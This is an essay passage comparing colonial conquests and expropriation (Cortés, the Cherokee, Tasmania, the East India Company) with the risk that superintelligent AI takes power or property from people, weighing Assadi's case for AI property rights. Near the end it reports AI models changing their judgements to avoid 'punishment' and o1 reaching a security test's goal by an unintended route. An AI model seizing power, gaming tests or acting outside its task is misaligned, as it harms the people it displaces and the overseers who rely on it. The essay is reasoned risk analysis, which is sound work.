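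The caveat seems right for Mexico and Peru, where epidemics disrupted both empires before they fell. Afonso's conquests are better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, because no epidemic helped him. But he captured ports and left the large inland states alone, and Sharman argues that Asian rulers cared much less about the sea than about land.

Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, but there were some notable ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. The Mapuche drove the Spanish out of seven towns, and the Dutch lost Taiwan. These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim that a small force can occasionally win. They do make his three cases a poor guide to the odds, although even low odds would be worrying if many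 AI systems tried.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligence would use technology people had not thought possible, "like the Aztecs facing down guns" (quoted in Quirk, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*). Guns were new to the Aztecs, but Cortés had few of them, and at least 97 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan was Indigenous. The surprise also wore off in Peru, where Inca forces were destroying Spanish columns in mountain passes four years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa. People might have much less time to adapt to an AI.

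James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which he wrote with extensive help from AI, collects historical parallels for thirteen risks from superintelligence. In his account, British settlers in Australia treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible, and a superintelligence could treat people the same way. His list shows that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are, because he chose cases in which the stronger side did serious harm.

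The list includes the English East India Company as a trading firm that became a ruler, but omits its century and a half of trade under Indian rulers. The company may still be Miller's most useful parallel because, like AI systems, it started with a limited role inside other people's institutions, and it took control of Bengal's taxes through a grant from the Mughal emperor.

### Why people do not trade with ants

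Sceptics of trade with a superintelligence often point out that people do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that this is because people cannot explain a job to ants or promise to pay them, whereas an AI could do both with people. Ants' weakness is not the reason, since they could do useful work that nobody can force them to do, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or keeping other insects off crops. Grace guesses that a million ants would work for about $5 worth of sugar a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean.

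Colonists could usually communicate with Indigenous people too, which made trade possible, but they could take land without its owners' understanding or cooperation. The Cherokee explained their position in English, in a newspaper and before the Supreme Court, and still lost their country. Grace's argument therefore applies better to people's labour than to the land and energy they use.

Grace notes that it would be useful to be able to tell ants, "go over there and we won't kill you". That example offers little comfort to the weaker side, because the Aboriginal Tasmanians who went to Flinders Island ended up with something close to that bargain. She also accepts that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. People would then have less to offer an AI than talking ants could offer people.

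### The fear of being next

*The case for AI property rights*, a January 2026 essay by Assadi, proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He expects AI systems to leave human property alone because each would fear being the next to lose its own. Salib and Goldstein want similar rights so that people and AI systems can profit from trading with each other, but Assadi's argument still applies if people have no useful work to sell and live on rents and dividends.

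Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then doubt that their own property was safe, and would work and invest less. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output in Russia fell by 80 per cent after the Bolsheviks seized most of the land and factories, although the country was also fighting a civil war.

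The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that AI systems could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that newer systems would eventually make each of them obsolete, so none would want such a rule. He accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly becomes strong enough to need nobody else. In his essay he puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent.

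### India, the Cherokee and Tasmania

Assadi also argues that total expropriation has been rare. British rule in India left much property with its owners, and some royal families kept their lands throughout. Hyderabad's rulers lost their state only in 1948, to independent India. But owners can keep their land and still lose much of what it produces, as happened under the company's taxes in Bengal.

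The company also annexed several Indian states in the 1840s and 1850s, including its old ally Awadh in 1856. Anger and fear over these annexations helped cause the rebellion of 1857, after which the British government promised the remaining princes that it wanted no more territory. This supports Assadi's view that taking from one owner alarms others. But the people the annexations alarmed were other Indians, and Britain changed its policy only after a war.

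Assadi contrasts Jefferson, who wanted the Cherokee to take up modern farming and give up the land they no longer needed, with Jackson, who had them removed. He blames removal on racism and on the government's inability to keep settlers out. He argues that removal was a mistake because other Native nations stopped trusting American promises, which made later wars worse.

The two policies were more alike than this suggests. Jefferson's government promised in 1802 to buy out the Indians in Georgia, and in his letter about debt the next year, he expected Native people either to become citizens or to move beyond the Mississippi. In the AXRP interview, Assadi himself calls Jefferson's plan a "semi-coerced sale". Lack of police is also a weak explanation for what Jackson and his successor did. The government used about 7,000 soldiers to round up the Cherokee in 1838 and could have sent some of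 them against the squatters instead.

Removal was expensive where people fought it, as the Seminoles did. There is less evidence that distrust over the Cherokee removal caused the later wars on the Plains, which had more immediate causes such as gold and the destruction of the bison. Other Native nations kept signing treaties in the 1850s, though often because they had little choice. Even if removal left the United States worse off overall, Georgia's settlers got the land and taxpayers elsewhere shared the cost. Similarly, an AI could gain from a theft that left other AI systems worse off.

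White Americans did not begin to doubt their own land titles after Indian removal. The law had put Native land in a separate category, and settlers' property stayed secure enough that they kept investing in it. AI systems might do the same with human property. Assadi could reply that a settler had no reason to expect Georgia to treat him as a Cherokee one day, whereas any AI might become obsolete. That difference is real, but it helps people only if AI systems conclude that people lost their property because they were obsolete, not because they were human.

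Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conqueror's interests. His reasons are the enormous gap in technology and the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The gap was very large, but he exaggerates it by comparing the Tasmanians to people from half a million years ago. They were modern humans whom rising seas had cut off about 12,000 years earlier. Negotiation was also possible, since Robinson reached agreements with several bands during the Black War, but the government then broke his promises.

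The main causes of death on Flinders Island are known, and Tasmanian Aboriginal people still exist, although Assadi also writes that the survivors died out for reasons nobody fully understands. Britain took mainland Australia without treaties too, from a much larger population, so Tasmania was not a complete exception.

Assadi is strictly right that conquerors rarely took everything, but Native nations in the 48 contiguous American states have lost more than 90 per cent of their land, and Māori about 95 per cent of theirs. For the people concerned, it matters more whether they can live on what is left than whether they lost everything.

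### Whether shared law protected the weaker party

Assadi thinks people would be safer if AI systems joined the economy gradually, under the same property law as people. He points out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, although it is far more sophisticated than he is. But neither of them makes the law, and a government stronger than both enforces it. Assadi expects AI systems to own most property eventually, and they would probably then have much influence over the law too.

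Sharing a legal system gave weaker peoples only limited protection when the stronger party controlled it. The Treaty of Waitangi gave Māori the rights of British subjects, but they lost much of their land through the Native Land Court. The Kiowa lost their case in the Supreme Court, and the army removed the Cherokee even though the same court had ruled in their favour.

Settlers could accept these losses without fearing for their own property, because most of the losses came through a legal procedure that applied only to Indigenous land. AI systems could do something similar to people, for example by setting taxes or fees that people could not afford. Assadi's argument is stronger against sudden confiscation than against slow losses of this kind, because slow losses would give other AI systems less reason to worry.

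The law did more for Tlaxcala, which could appeal to a distant Crown with its own reasons to restrain the colonists. People might get similar help if some AI systems benefited from protecting them against other systems. In the AXRP interview, Assadi suggests that AI systems might police each other, but he accepts that one theft could set off a chain reaction.

### How AI differs from a colonial power

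Colonial powers were often short of workers, which gave them a reason to keep some conquered people alive. The Dutch had to ship slaves to Banda, and Spain protected village farmland partly because it helped feed the men at Potosí. But a company can copy an AI system as many times as its computers allow. A stronger AI might therefore need human labour only until it had enough machines.

Disease would not hold AI back the way malaria and yellow fever held Europeans back in West Africa. It also would not help AI by accident, the way smallpox helped the Spaniards in Mexico.

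Settlers wanted the same farmland as the people they displaced, but AI needs land mainly for computers and power supplies, which could go in deserts or eventually in space. This might delay a conflict, as poor soil protected the Cree around York Factory. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes far more energy than that, and he thinks an ASI that did not care about people would not leave them even a small amount.

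The Aztecs could not choose what kind of Spaniards arrived. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a non-historian's comparison of the Aztecs, Māori and Aboriginal Australians, says that even now it is hard to know what Moctezuma should have done. It suggests that a weaker people does better if it quickly adopts the newcomers' technology, stays united and makes clear that a war would be costly. Māori did much of this, which got them better terms than Aboriginal Australians, but they still lost most of their land.

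Unlike Māori, people today are building the stronger party themselves, so they can test an AI system before using it and examine its internal workings, although they do not yet understand these workings well. AI systems also learn from human writing, and Assadi says the values of leading models seem closer to his own than the average person's do.

A shared culture does not reliably protect a weaker society. The New Englanders and the Acadians were both Christian farmers who had traded with each other for decades before the Acadians were deported in 1755. Still, some colonial officials felt sympathy for the people they ruled or worried about their country's reputation, and this occasionally restrained them. An AI might have more sympathy for people than those officials did, or it might have none.

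AI systems are also property at present, so in law they are closer to slaves than to settlers. Assadi warns that slave revolts have led to massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, and thinks that giving AI systems rights would reduce this danger. Miller's essay also discusses hired soldiers who turned on their employers. In Egypt, for example, the Mamluks, soldiers whom the sultans had bought as slaves, took over the state in 1250. An AI system that people own and have come to rely on is more like these slaves and soldiers than like Cortés.

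For now, AI systems depend on people to supply chips and electricity, make repairs and direct much of their work, so people still have something to withhold. Assadi expects a long period of cooperation because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, but he also expects them to catch up eventually.

### Whether AI has aims of its own

Comparing AI to a colonial power assumes that AI will want something for itself, as Georgia's settlers wanted farms whether or not anyone told them to take Cherokee land. An AI system might have no aims beyond the tasks people give it, in which case the stronger party would be whoever controlled it. Colonial history would then be more useful for thinking about what people with powerful AI might do to people without it.

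The evidence about current systems is mixed. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a test in which AI models judged some work positively about 74 per cent of the time, but judged the same work positively only 3 per cent of the time when testers said that positive judgements would lead to "punishment". The reviewer thinks the models were taking consequences into account, but calls this "not yet a goal".

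Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent, whether or not it has anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish defends every pawn, though it has no emotions. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and made it reveal the text the model had to find.

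The o1 model was still doing a task that people had set, rather than seeking land or power for itself, but this difference may not protect anyone in the way. The East India Company's officials conquered Bengal even though its directors wanted profits from trade.

Assadi's proposal also depends on AI systems having lasting aims. He would give property rights only to systems whose desires stay much the same from one situation to another. An AI that did not care what it owned next year would have no reason to fear being the next to lose its property.
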